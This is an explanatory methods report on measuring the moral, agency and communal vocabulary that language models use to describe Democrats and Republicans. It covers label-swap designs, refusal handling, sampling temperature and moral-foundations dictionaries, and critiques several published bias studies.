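# How language models describe Democrats and Republicans: measuring moral and agency vocabulary

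## What is measured, and what would count as bias

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which people ask about politics. Most arguments about political bias in these chatbots concern the opinions they give. Bias can also appear in the words they use when asked, in neutral terms, what Democrats or Republicans are like, because an answer can be polite about both parties and still treat them differently.

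The basic test is a label swap, which runs the same prompt twice and changes only the party label (the word or phrase that names the group). For example, "Describe Democrats in Congress in one sentence" is run again with "Republicans" in place of "Democrats". In an invented pair of answers, the first is "Democrats in Congress believe in fairness and equal dignity, and care about protecting people who have little", and the second is "Republicans in Congress push for lower taxes, fight new regulations and block spending they oppose." The example would work equally well with the parties reversed. Neither sentence insults anyone, and a reader might accept both as true. But the first describes a party's values, while the second describes only a party's actions, and someone who sees that pattern often enough may come to think that only one party acts on principle.

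### How a model comes to associate words with a party label

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text, before any training to act as an assistant. During training, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next in the text slightly more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the probabilities reflect the habits of the people who wrote the text. If writers often put "blocked" soon after "Republicans", the model will give "blocked" a higher probability there.

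Here, a word is associated with a party label when the label makes the word more probable. The strength of the association is the word's probability after one label divided by its probability after the other. If "fight" has a probability of 0.03 in the Republican version of a prompt and 0.02 in the Democratic version, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no association either way. Taking the natural logarithm of the ratio makes the scale symmetrical, so equal probabilities give 0, this example gives about +0.41, and an equally strong association with the Democratic label would give about −0.41.

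A small difference at the start of an answer can grow. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) explains that language models generate text one step at a time, with each new word depending on the words before it. If the first verb is "believe", a phrase like "in fairness" follows naturally, whereas "push" will probably lead to a bill or a tax cut.

Some of the text that names a party is written by its opponents, who have to use the name where members can write "we". So some of what a model associates with "Democrats" will be language that Republicans use about Democrats, and vice versa. These associations are probabilities, and they do not show that the model holds a view of either party.

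Most people only use chat models, which are base models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and answer users, partly by having people rate their answers. This training can change how a model talks about parties. It also lets researchers ask the model a plain question, whereas a base model needs the opening of a sentence to continue, such as "Republicans in Congress are known for". A commercial chatbot typically adds standing instructions to the chat model, and sometimes a memory of the user's earlier conversations.

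### Moral, agency and communal vocabulary

Moral vocabulary consists of words used to judge right and wrong or to name a moral concern. The judging words can express praise ("honest", "fair", "principled") or blame ("corrupt", "cruel", "hypocritical"). Nouns such as "fairness" and "loyalty" name a moral concern without indicating whether the party lives up to it.

Agency vocabulary presents a group as acting, deciding or dominating. "Lead" and "deliver" usually express praise, "obstruct" and "seize" usually express blame, and many of the most common words, such as "push", "fight" and "block", can express either. For example, "block" can describe a party stopping a popular bill or stopping an abuse of power.

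Communal vocabulary, such as "help", "support" and "share", presents a group as caring for others or cooperating with them. Some communal words, such as "coddle", "pander" and "collude", express blame. Counting communal words as well as agency words distinguishes a party described in communal terms instead of agency terms from one described with few words of either kind.

The type of word and its tone are separate matters. A party will have a high count of moral words whether every answer calls it corrupt or every answer calls it honest. A finding that Republicans get more moral words could therefore reflect praise or blame, and readers can't tell which unless the two are counted separately. Conversely, the two invented sentences about Congress are similar in tone but very different in type, so a tool that only scored text as positive or negative might find little difference between them.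 The measures in BOLD cover sentiment, abusive language, attitudes toward demographic groups, gendered wording and emotional qualities. One of the emotional scales, dominance, is fairly close to agency, but none of the measures counts moral words.

The categories also overlap. "Protect" sounds moral to some readers and communal to others, and "fight corruption" combines an agency verb with a moral noun. Anyone who builds a dictionary of moral or agency words has to decide how to classify such cases.

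### Describing a party, speaking as a member, favouring a policy

A chatbot can be left-wing or right-wing in more than one way. The moral and agency vocabulary it uses to describe the parties is one of them, and people often confuse this with two other kinds of political behaviour.

Role-played answers are weak evidence of the words a model would choose for Republicans when it has not been assigned a role. A chat model told to answer as a Republican voter will imitate partisan speech, and a good imitation should be warm about its own side and harsh about the other. Heavy moral language in the answer may therefore show only that the model followed the instruction.

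The other is the set of policies that a model's answers favour when a user makes it choose. Here there is some direct evidence that the behaviours don't always occur together. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in about autumn 2025 for *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* The Political Compass Test has 62 questions and places the respondent on a social and an economic scale. The Political Typology Quiz, from the polling organisation Pew Research Center, has 16 questions and sorts people into groups from left to right. The researchers asked every question three times, each time in a new chat. When a chatbot declined to answer, they told it up to five times to pick one of the options.

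The mainstream chatbots mostly leaned left when they answered, but not on the Pew quiz question that involves rating Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100. On that question, nearly every chatbot gave both parties 50 or gave no rating. The clear exception was Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social media company Gab, which gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70.

So a left-leaning score on policy does not tell you how a chatbot will rate the parties. But the ratings of 50 are limited evidence of balance, because a request for a score out of 100 is obviously political and developers can train a model to avoid taking sides on it, while a request for a short description looks harmless. A chatbot that rates both parties at 50 could still describe one by its values and the other by its tactics, and the quizzes could not have detected that.

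Even the policy results depend on the test used. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored clearly further to the right on the Political Compass Test than it had in an earlier study, but the Pew quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal".

### Different words, an effect of the label, unfair treatment

If a label swap shows more moral words for one party, someone reporting that result might claim that the words differ, that the party label causes the difference, or that the difference is unfair. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it.

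Chatbots give different answers to the same prompt, so a researcher has to account for chance before concluding that the words used for each party differ. In the Brookings tests, Arya was an extreme case, answering 42.5% of the questions inconsistently over three tries. One answer per party, as in the invented pair about Congress, is therefore not enough to show a difference.

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary audit from Princeton, shows how to handle this, although it studied ChatGPT's memory rather than party labels. In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users asked political questions through their own accounts. They asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side),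 without being told which answers had used memory.

The researchers took the gap between answers with and without memory and subtracted the gap between two answers under the same setting. This left a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. Without the repeated runs, nobody could have told this small effect from ordinary variation. A label swap needs the same check. The gap between "Democrats" answers and "Republicans" answers has to be larger than the gap between two batches of "Democrats" answers.

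Only the label changed, so if the gap holds up over many runs, the label must have caused it, but perhaps indirectly. The invented Republican sentence is about taxes, regulation and spending, and almost any text on those subjects uses many words for pushing and blocking. The label may have changed the subject, and the subject may have changed the wording, which is a topic effect. To show that the label changes the wording directly, a researcher needs descriptions of both parties on the same subject.

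The rest of the context has to stay fixed. In the Princeton audit, turning memory on moved answers toward the user's own party by about 0.10 standard deviations. Someone who runs a label swap from a personal account with memory on may partly be measuring the effect of their own history with the chatbot.

Counts cannot show that a model is unfair without a standard to compare them with. BOLD, a dataset of 23,679 sentence openings for testing bias in generated text, defines a model as biased if it disproportionately produces text that people often perceive as negative, unfair, prejudiced or stereotypical about a group or an idea. Dhamala and colleagues make an exception for fascism. They include it in the dataset to compare extreme ideologies with moderate ones, but they do not count negative text about it as bias.

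That exception is sensible, but if some groups may deserve harsher words than others, a difference in wording does not by itself show bias. BOLD tests ideologies, such as liberalism and conservatism, not the two parties. The exception is much harder to apply to parties, because Americans disagree about which one deserves harsher words. If Republicans in Congress really did block more bills than Democrats, a model that used "block" more often for Republicans would be describing events correctly, and a developer who evened out the verb would make the model less accurate. Someone who wants equal treatment would still call the original gap unfair, while someone who wants accuracy would not, even if they agreed on every number.

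### How many people ask, and what the US government requires

In February 2026, 49% of US adults said they use AI chatbots, according to the Pew report *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The share was almost the same among Republicans (49%) and Democrats (50%), counting independents who lean toward either party.

Far fewer people use chatbots for election information. In mid-October 2026, a few weeks before the midterms, 8% of adults said they were using chatbots for information about the elections (Van Green 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Figures from other surveys are higher because the questions were different. In a May poll of registered voters by Change Research, 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots (caucusai, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*). The Algorithms+Elections Project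 cites a figure from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center that 40% of adults have used AI for election-related information. The 8% is the safest figure for deliberate use during the campaign.

People probably encounter language models' wording more often without seeking it out than through deliberate use. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of adults at least sometimes see AI summaries along with the links when they search.

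Openly partisan answers seem to be rare. The judges in the Princeton audit found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The slant they did find appeared to come from what the answers emphasised, with no substantial difference in tone or sources. Counting moral and agency words is one way to look for differences in emphasis, though vocabulary is only an indirect measure of it.

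The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The two principles can conflict, as the example of the blocked bills suggests. The rule for developers also depends on intent, which a word count cannot measure. A model that picked up a lopsided vocabulary from its training text might fail the neutrality requirement even if nobody intended the imbalance.

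*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget director, explains how agencies should apply the order. New contracts for language models must include terms on both principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. National security systems are exempt. An agency that wants more assurance may ask a vendor for the results and methods of its bias tests. The memorandum gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example, and a label swap produces one of the simplest such pairs.

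The memorandum does not specify which pairs to use, what to measure in the answers or how large a gap is too large. Hickok (2026) objects that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies only weak scrutiny to existing contracts. A vendor could report that its chatbot rates both parties at 50 out of 100 without ever examining the words the chatbot uses to describe them.

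## Getting comparable descriptions of the two parties

A label swap changes only a word or two, but the person running it still has to decide what to call the parties, what to ask, how many answers to collect and what to do when the model declines to answer. Any of these choices can create or hide a gap between the parties before anyone counts the moral and agency words.

### Choosing the label

"Republicans" can mean voters, politicians or the party as an organisation. News stories often use the word for legislators, as in "Republicans blocked the bill", so a prompt about "Republicans" may elicit verbs for what legislators do. "People who support the Republican Party" refers to voters, who do not take those actions. A researcher could find a gap between the parties in agency words with one label and no gap with the other, and both results could be correct. The label should name the group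 that the conclusion will be about.

The two labels also have to match in form. "Democrats in Congress" goes with "Republicans in Congress", and "the Democratic Party" with "the Republican Party". Republicans often use "the Democrat Party" as a jab, so using that label would tie the description of Democrats to text written by their opponents.

Politicians' names are poor substitutes for a party label. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024, including asking "Which candidate is most [trait]?" for many traits. Joe Biden outscored both Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on "principled", and Harris scored low, although she and Biden are both Democrats. After the Democrats nominated Harris in August, Biden's scores fell on almost every trait. His share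 of "likable" and "compassionate" went mostly to Harris, but his share of "competent" and "trustworthy" went mostly to Trump. The researchers warn that they cannot say the nomination caused these shifts. Still, if the models had tied competence and trustworthiness to the party, one would expect Biden's share of those traits to go to Harris.

Lower-case spellings cause a different problem, because "democratic" and "republican" also name forms of government. "Democratic" is often used as praise, while "republican" may bring up Ireland or the Spanish Civil War. The BOLD dataset gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. It has a separate group of 342 sentence openings about democracy, and Dhamala and colleagues classed about 4% of the texts in that group as fearful, compared with 12% for left-wing ideologies and 13% for right-wing ones. A lower-case prompt could pick up some of that calmer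 language for Democrats only. Capital letters and the word "Party" remove most of the ambiguity.

### Four ways to ask

Researchers have used four main designs to get descriptions. All four work with chat models, but only the first two in the table work with base models.

| Design | Example | Works on base models? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | "Four words that describe Republicans are:" | Yes | Produces few verbs |
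| Sentence continuation | "Republicans in Congress are known for" | Yes | The opening steers what follows |
| Open question | "What are Republicans in Congress like?" | Not reliably | Refusals and disclaimers |
| Forced assignment | "Write Democrats or Republicans after each word: honest, corrupt..." | Not reliably | The model has to choose even when a word fits both |

Asking for a list of words that describe a group works well enough for measuring moral vocabulary, but it can miss agency vocabulary. People and models mostly respond with adjectives and nouns, while much of the agency vocabulary consists of verbs. A word-list study could therefore detect a moral gap and miss an agency gap of the same size.

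### Word lists, and whose voice they record

The best-known word-list study of the two parties, *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), is now dated because it used GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. The study started from a survey in which Americans had listed four words to describe each party. For each of 2,107 respondents, Argyle and colleagues wrote a short first-person backstory giving the person's ideology, party, race, gender, income and age. They followed it with a request for "four words that typically describe people who support the Democratic Party", or the Republican Party, and GPT-3 continued the text.

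After dropping unusable answers, the researchers had 7,675 lists, 4,083 written by GPT-3 and 3,592 by people. They hired 2,873 raters to judge the lists without telling them which ones GPT-3 had written. Raters found personality or character traits in 66.5% of GPT-3's lists and 72.3% of the human ones. They guessed the list writer's party correctly 52.8% of the time for GPT-3 and 60.1% for humans. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

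The trait figures are only loosely related to moral vocabulary, because words like "lazy" or "clever" would count as traits just as "bigoted" and "moral" do. The two percentages also combine the lists about both parties, so they cannot show which party got more trait words.

A more basic limit is that GPT-3 was role-playing many different speakers, each defined by a backstory, or persona. Writing as a young conservative who strongly supports the Republicans, it described Democrats as "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". Writing as a very liberal Democrat, it described Republicans as "Ignorant", "Racist", "Misogynist" and "Homophobic". The average of these descriptions therefore depends on who was in the survey. With more Republican personas, the same model would describe Democrats more negatively on average.

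Argyle and colleagues point out that subgroups' views can differ drastically from what GPT-3 writes in its default voice, without a backstory. Later persona work also doesn't measure this default voice. For example, *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) asks simulated Democrats and Republicans how each party's moral standing compares with that of other Americans, which is a good way to study what partisans think of each other.

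A prompt for a label swap should contain as few descriptive words as possible, because the model may repeat them. In one published example, a persona introduced as liberal, female and poor described Democrats as "Liberal", "Young", "Female" and "Poor". In another, a persona introduced as a conservative white man described Republicans as "Conservative", "Male", "White (or Caucasian)" and "Christian". Three of the four descriptions in each list were already in the prompt.

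### Continuing a sentence

Sentence continuation is the natural design for a base model, but the opening strongly influences what the model writes. "Republicans believe in" will elicit values, as it would with almost any other group in place of Republicans, and "Republicans are trying to" will elicit actions. A fair test uses many openings and the same ones for both parties.

BOLD (2021), also a historical example now, took its openings from Wikipedia. Dhamala and colleagues cut each sentence off after its first few words, so an opening might read "The core principle of council communism". They then had three early language models, GPT-2, BERT and CTRL, write continuations. The openings for left-wing and right-wing ideologies came from different sentences, so they differed in more than the ideology's label.

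BOLD also has only 113 left-wing and 82 right-wing prompts, so a single text moves a percentage by 0.9 points on the left and 1.2 on the right. For GPT-2, the emotion measure classed nine texts in each group as angry. That is 8.0% of left-wing texts and 11.0% of right-wing texts, and the percentages differ only because there are fewer right-wing texts. Even fewer texts scored high on dominance, the measure closest to agency, with no model producing more than four for either side.

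Before scoring a text, BOLD replaced the name of the ideology with "XYZ" so that the name itself could not affect the score. This precaution is worth copying, and it also works for "Democrats" and "Republicans".

### Asking an open question

An open question is closest to what people type into a chatbot, and it lets the model answer with both verbs and adjectives. Small changes in its wording can still change what it measures. Cen and colleagues also asked for the ten adjectives "most commonly associated with" each candidate, which measures reputation. A model could answer "corrupt" because many people call the candidate that, even if it wouldn't use the word in its own description.

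The length limit should also be the same for both parties, and high enough that answers rarely reach it. The same researchers told the models to answer in 100 words or fewer and cut answers off after 128 tokens. Many answers from models with web search ended before they got to the point, which made them look more alike than they were.

### Making the model choose

Forced assignment avoids the length problem by asking the model which party each word in a given list belongs to. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea from a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words with groups. The published version, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), calls it the LLM Word Association Test. The prompt lists words in random order and tells the model to write one of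 two group names after each.

Applied to this topic, the list might contain eight moral words and eight agency words. The score would be:

(moral words given to Democrats ÷ all words given to Democrats) + (agency words given to Republicans ÷ all words given to Republicans) − 1

Suppose a model gives Democrats six of the moral words and four of the agency words, and gives Republicans the other two moral words and the other four agency words. The score is 6/10 + 4/6 − 1, or about 0.27. A score of 0 means the two parties received the same mix, 1 means Democrats got all the moral words and Republicans all the agency words, and −1 means the reverse. If the model gives every word to one party, the score is undefined because the formula divides by zero for the other party.

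Bai and colleagues ran the test on eight chat models, using stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found biased associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. GPT-4, one of the eight, had shown little bias when they gave it BOLD's prompts. They argue that training teaches models to avoid openly biased statements but leaves the associations in place, where their test can detect them.

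The test shows the direction of an association better than its strength, so a large score may not mean a strong association. In one example, GPT-4 gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". A strong association would produce that pattern, but so would a weak one if the model picked the slightly more probable name every time.

A Princeton student project, *Measuring U.S. Partisan Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), applied the test to the parties, using two OpenAI models, xAI's Grok 2 and DeepSeek V3. All four tended to pair morality-related phrases with Democrats and corruption-related phrases with Republicans. Both kinds of phrase are moral vocabulary, so the result reflects whether the models associate each party with praise or blame, not how many moral words they use to describe it.

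Newer models may also score differently, because many work through a problem in text before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reran the test on social stereotypes with this reasoning switched on and found that the reasoning lowers some scores. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) describes a related method, which compares models' word associations with people's.

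### What "91% biased" meant

The most striking published numbers about the party labels also come from forced choices. *Beyond Western Politics* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reported bias rates above 91% for all six models tested, based on 5,280 responses. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, two Claude models and two Mistral models.

Each prompt contained two sentences that were identical except for the name of a party or leader, from either the United States or India. The model had to say which sentence was "more logically plausible". Half the topics were flattering and half were damning. The paper's "neutral" set included "fulfillment of promises" and "engagement in corruption and fraud". The adversarial set had much more extreme topics, such as rigging national elections or every party member having a perfect legal record.

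The researchers asked each question three times and counted the prompt as biased if the model named one of the two options every time, even if its choice varied. A model that chose at random would have scored 100%, and so would one that favoured the two parties equally often. The 91% therefore measures how often the model answered, and a model could score low only by refusing. Half the prompts are positive, so any model that answers everything will split evenly between positive and negative associations, yet the paper treats that split as a sign of systematic bias.

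The counts by party are much better evidence. The models matched Democrats with the positive topic 600 times and Republicans 48 times. They matched Democrats with the negative topic 43 times and Republicans 580 times. (The paper gives the first ratio as 14 to 1, but its counts make it 12.5 to 1.) Chance would not produce splits this large. When these models had to choose, they clearly tended to praise Democrats and blame Republicans.

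It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary descriptions. The US party questions used only about 40 topics, so most of those 1,271 choices must be repeats of the same topic with the same model. The word "plausible" may also have led the models to draw on the news. One topic in the separate questions about leaders was "multiple legal indictments", and linking that to Trump is factually correct. The study sorted its topics into positive and negative, so it can't show whether models would use more moral words, or more agency words, for one party than the other in descriptions they wrote themselves.

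### Order, temperature and repeated samples

Kumar and colleagues did reverse the order of the two names, which matters because order can change a model's answers. In 2023, a widely reported paper concluded that ChatGPT agreed with Democrats most of the time. For each question in a list, its prompt asked for the model's own answer, then the average Democrat's, then the average Republican's. According to *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, a critique of the paper, Colin Fraser swapped the Democrat and the Republican, and the model's "opinions" then agreed with Republicans most of the time.

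The simplest way to get comparable descriptions is to ask about each party in a new chat. If one prompt asks for both, the second description will depend partly on the first, since a model that has just called one party "principled" may describe the other in contrast or avoid repeating the word. Forced-choice questions have to name both parties, so each party should come first in half the prompts.

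Another setting to keep fixed is temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. A temperature of T changes each token's probability p to p^(1/T), and the program then rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged, and as T approaches 0, the chance of choosing the most probable token approaches 1.

Low temperatures can therefore make a small gap look much larger. For example, the only possible verbs might be "believe" and "push", with probabilities of 55% and 45% after the Democratic label and the reverse after the Republican label. At a temperature of 1, "believe" appears in 55% of Democratic answers and 45% of Republican ones, a gap of 10 points. At 0.7, the setting Argyle and colleagues used for GPT-3, the gap grows to about 14 points. At 0, it is 100 points. A study of how strongly a label changes the wording should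 use a temperature of 1, or the default setting to reproduce what users see.

A model can give different answers on different days, even at a temperature of 0. Cen and colleagues used that setting for most of their models and still saw answers fluctuate. They also saw lasting shifts on particular dates, and some of these shifts matched no announced update. A researcher who collected all the Democratic answers in one week and all the Republican answers in the next could mistake the effect of an update for an effect of the label. Alternating the two labels within the same session avoids this.

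The more answers the study collects, the smaller the gap it can detect. Suppose a model uses a moral word in 30% of its answers about each party. With 100 answers per party, chance alone will often produce gaps of several points, and the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 13 points. With 1,000 answers per party, the margin falls to about 4 points.

That calculation assumes independent answers, but repeated answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other. A thousand answers to a single prompt mainly show how the model responds to that prompt, rather than how it describes the party in general. Fifty differently worded prompts with 20 answers each would give a better picture from the same number of answers. The margin of error should then be calculated by resampling whole prompts, keeping all the answers to each one together.

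### Counting refusals before words

Some prompts will produce no description, and how many depends on the design as well as the model. The 2023 critique found that GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 of 62 political statements, but responded directly to about 80% of them when it had to pick from a list. Among more recent models, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) recorded refusal rates from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 10% for Grok 4.3 on a test of political even-handedness. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations that asked for its view directly, but refusals nearly disappeared when the user argued a position instead.

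Even a low overall refusal rate can distort the comparison if most of the refusals concern one party. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) found that Claude 3 Haiku, by then an old model, refused to predict Harris's favourability ratings but not Trump's. Refusals can also depend on the user's politics. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that models declined the same question more often when the user's profile suggested that the user was conservative.

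Refusals can hide a difference in how a model describes the two parties. In an invented example, a researcher sends a model 100 prompts about each party. The model answers 95 about Democrats, and 38 of those answers contain a moral word. It answers 70 about Republicans, and 28 of those contain one. The rate among answered prompts is 40% for both parties. If the model had answered every prompt, the rate would have been between 38% and 43% for Democrats and between 28% and 58% for Republicans, so the researcher can't tell which party's rate would have been higher.

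Models may also refuse more often for some kinds of words than for others. When Cen and colleagues asked which candidate best fitted each trait, the share of non-answers was above 40% for every trait, but higher for "ethical" and "weak" than for "tenacious" and "popular". If that pattern holds for parties, models will leave more questions unanswered about moral vocabulary than about agency vocabulary.

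Keeping refusals and scoring them like other answers doesn't help. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with prompts about Americans and North Koreans. In one of its two datasets, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones. The researchers ran every refusal through seven bias-scoring tools, and none identified the difference. Several treated the polite refusals as unbiased text, so the group that Llama refused more often appeared to be treated better. One word list did react, but only because it counted the "can" in "I can't". A party study could easily make the same mistake, since "I want to be fair to both sides" contains a moral word but describes neither party.

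Counting refusals as neutral answers can also create an effect. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measured how far models' positions shifted toward the user's politics. On climate change, the shift for Google's Gemma was 0.20 among genuine answers but rose to 0.69 when refusals were scored as centrist answers, because Gemma had refused mostly climate sceptics.

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the results for the remaining answers. They suggest a third category for responses that open with a disclaimer but still answer the question, which are common when chatbots discuss politics. Someone also has to check the refusals by hand. In their other dataset, 20 of Llama's refusals used a curly apostrophe in "can't", and a filter that matched only the straight apostrophe missed them all. This lowered the ratio between the two groups'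 refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15.

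## Scoring words for morality and agency

After collecting a few hundred descriptions of each party, a researcher has to turn the words into numbers. Most studies use a dictionary, which is a list of words sorted into categories in advance, and a program that counts how often words from each category appear. Anyone can rerun the count to check it. But simple counts go wrong easily on political text, where writers quote accusations, deny them, and use words like "rights" in the names of policies.

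### Moral Foundations Theory and its dictionaries

The best-known moral dictionaries come from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed to explain why people disagree about right and wrong. The theory proposes five foundations of moral judgement, each pairing a virtue with a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity (or purity) and degradation. It predicts that liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five more evenly.

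Psychologists disagree about how many foundations there are and how well the theory holds across cultures. The theory's supporters have proposed a sixth foundation, liberty and oppression, but the standard dictionaries have no category for it. This gap matters a lot for the US parties, because a description of a party that cares about freedom from government may get a low moral score.

Simmons (2022), in *Moral Mimicry*, applied three versions of the dictionary to text from language models.

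| Dictionary | Size | How it classifies a word |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 324 word stems | One or more of 11 categories: a virtue and a vice for each foundation, plus general morality |
| Version 2.0 | 2,014 words | One of 10 categories, with no general one |
| Extended | 3,270 words | A score from 0 to 1 for every foundation |

The scores in the extended dictionary come from people who marked moral content in news articles. If the word "court" appeared 200 times in those articles, and readers had linked the passage to fairness in 50 of those cases, its fairness score would be 50/200, or 0.25. These scores pick up weak associations that a yes-or-no list misses. But a dry summary of several court cases could get a high fairness score even if it contains no moral judgement.

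To score a text, a program adds up the counts or scores for each foundation. Simmons then divided each total by the sum for all five:

share of a foundation = score for that foundation ÷ total score for all five foundations

A description with three fairness words and one loyalty word would score 75% for fairness and 25% for loyalty. These shares show which moral concerns a text emphasises, but not how much moral vocabulary it contains. A long description with one fairness word and no other moral words scores 100% for fairness, and so does a short one with ten. To find out whether descriptions of one party use more moral vocabulary, a researcher has to divide the number of moral words by the total number of words in the text.

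Simmons also merged the virtue and vice categories and left out the general one, because the study was about the foundations themselves. A study of party descriptions should keep virtue and vice separate and include the general category. Otherwise "cruel" and "compassionate" count as the same thing, and a word like "immoral", which fits no single foundation, may not count at all.

Version 2.0 also lists "share" as a care word, although it is just as clearly a communal word. Researchers who count both kinds must decide how to classify such words before they look at the results, because a choice made afterward could produce the finding.

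### Judgements, concerns and policies

Descriptions of a party use moral words in different ways. "Corrupt" in "Republicans are corrupt" is a judgement of the party, "fairness" in "Republicans care about fairness" is a concern attributed to it, and "rights" in "Republicans support gun rights" is only part of the name of a policy. If a researcher counts all of these together, a high total could mean that the model moralises about the party or just that it listed the party's positions.

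Policy names are the easiest of these to overlook. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) compiled 1,000 two-word phrases for each party that its members of Congress use much more than their opponents do. The Democratic phrases include "affordable care", "gun violence" and "voting rights", and the Republican ones include "religious freedom", "illegal immigrants" and "job creators". A description that only lists a party's usual causes will therefore contain moral-sounding words such as "care", "violence", "rights" and "freedom". A better program would first count whole policy phrases separately, then search the remaining text for single moral words.

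The same problem appears when ordinary people write about politics. In *How Polarized are Online Conversations about Childhood?* (2024), a study of Twitter, Democrats were somewhat more likely than Republicans to discuss care and fairness. But among the moral words that best separated the parties (ranked by log-odds scores, which measure how distinctive a word is of one group), Democrats' words were more often about race and health, and Republicans' were more often about religion.

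Human raters can distinguish moral judgement, moral concern and tone if they are told to score each one separately. Argyle and colleagues had people rate four-word lists about the parties. The raters marked whether each list mentioned personality traits, policy issues or social groups, and separately whether it was positive or negative. The same form would work for a chatbot's descriptions, with "moral judgement" and "moral concern" in place of "personality traits".

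There is direct evidence about the concerns that models attribute to each party, although it comes from ratings instead of words. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models which moral considerations matter to Democrats and to Republicans. They compared the models' answers with a survey in which 919 people had answered for themselves. To measure exaggeration they used a number called γ (gamma):

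predicted Republican average = (1 + γ) × real Republican average − γ × real Democratic average

The prediction is accurate if γ is 0, but a positive γ means the model places Republicans further from Democrats than they really are. For example, if the true averages on loyalty were 4 for Republicans and 3 for Democrats, a γ of 0.6 would give a prediction for Republicans of 1.6 × 4 − 0.6 × 3, or 4.6.

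On the moral questions, γ was positive for five of the six models, ranging from 0.02 for Llama 2 to 0.90 for Qwen 2.5, with GPT-4 at 0.60. For the sixth, a small version of Llama 3, it was −0.33. The values varied widely around most of these averages, so the size of the exaggeration is uncertain. Most models especially overstated Republicans' concern for loyalty and authority, and were closer to the truth on harm and purity.

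This suggests that a model might overuse words like "loyalty" and "order" when it describes Republicans, but the study collected ratings rather than descriptions. Rating how much a party cares about loyalty is also different from judging that the party is loyal.

### The same moral words with different meanings

Even a correctly classified word can mean different things in descriptions of different parties. Kraft and Klemmensen (2023), in *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*, studied this in 349 speeches by American and British politicians, including State of the Union addresses and party convention speeches. When they counted words with version 2.0 of the moral dictionary, they found few consistent differences between left and right in how often speakers used each category or which words they used within it.

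They then compared the contexts in which the words appeared. For each foundation, they took every sentence containing one of its words, removed the word itself, and converted the rest of the sentence into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists). They measured the similarity of two sentences by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

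cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. A result of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. If the parties use moral words differently, sentences from the same party should be more similar on average than sentences from opposing parties.

In Britain, the difference was clearest for fairness. In the American speeches, only loyalty showed a difference, and the evidence was fairly weak (p < 0.10), though the gap seemed to grow over time.

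In the researchers' example from the 2016 presidential debates, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump both talked about paying a "fair share". Clinton meant taxes on the wealthy and Trump meant what NATO countries spend on defence, but a dictionary scores the phrase the same for both candidates.

Kraft and Klemmensen call this a difference in meaning and acknowledge that it is also a difference in topic. They checked the debates separately because both candidates have to answer the same questions. In the debates, the contexts differed for care (p < 0.10), but the difference for loyalty was small and not statistically significant. Democrats also used more loyalty and authority words than Republicans there, the opposite of what Moral Foundations Theory predicts. Parties also tend to moralise more when they are out of power, according to *Red and blue language* (2024).

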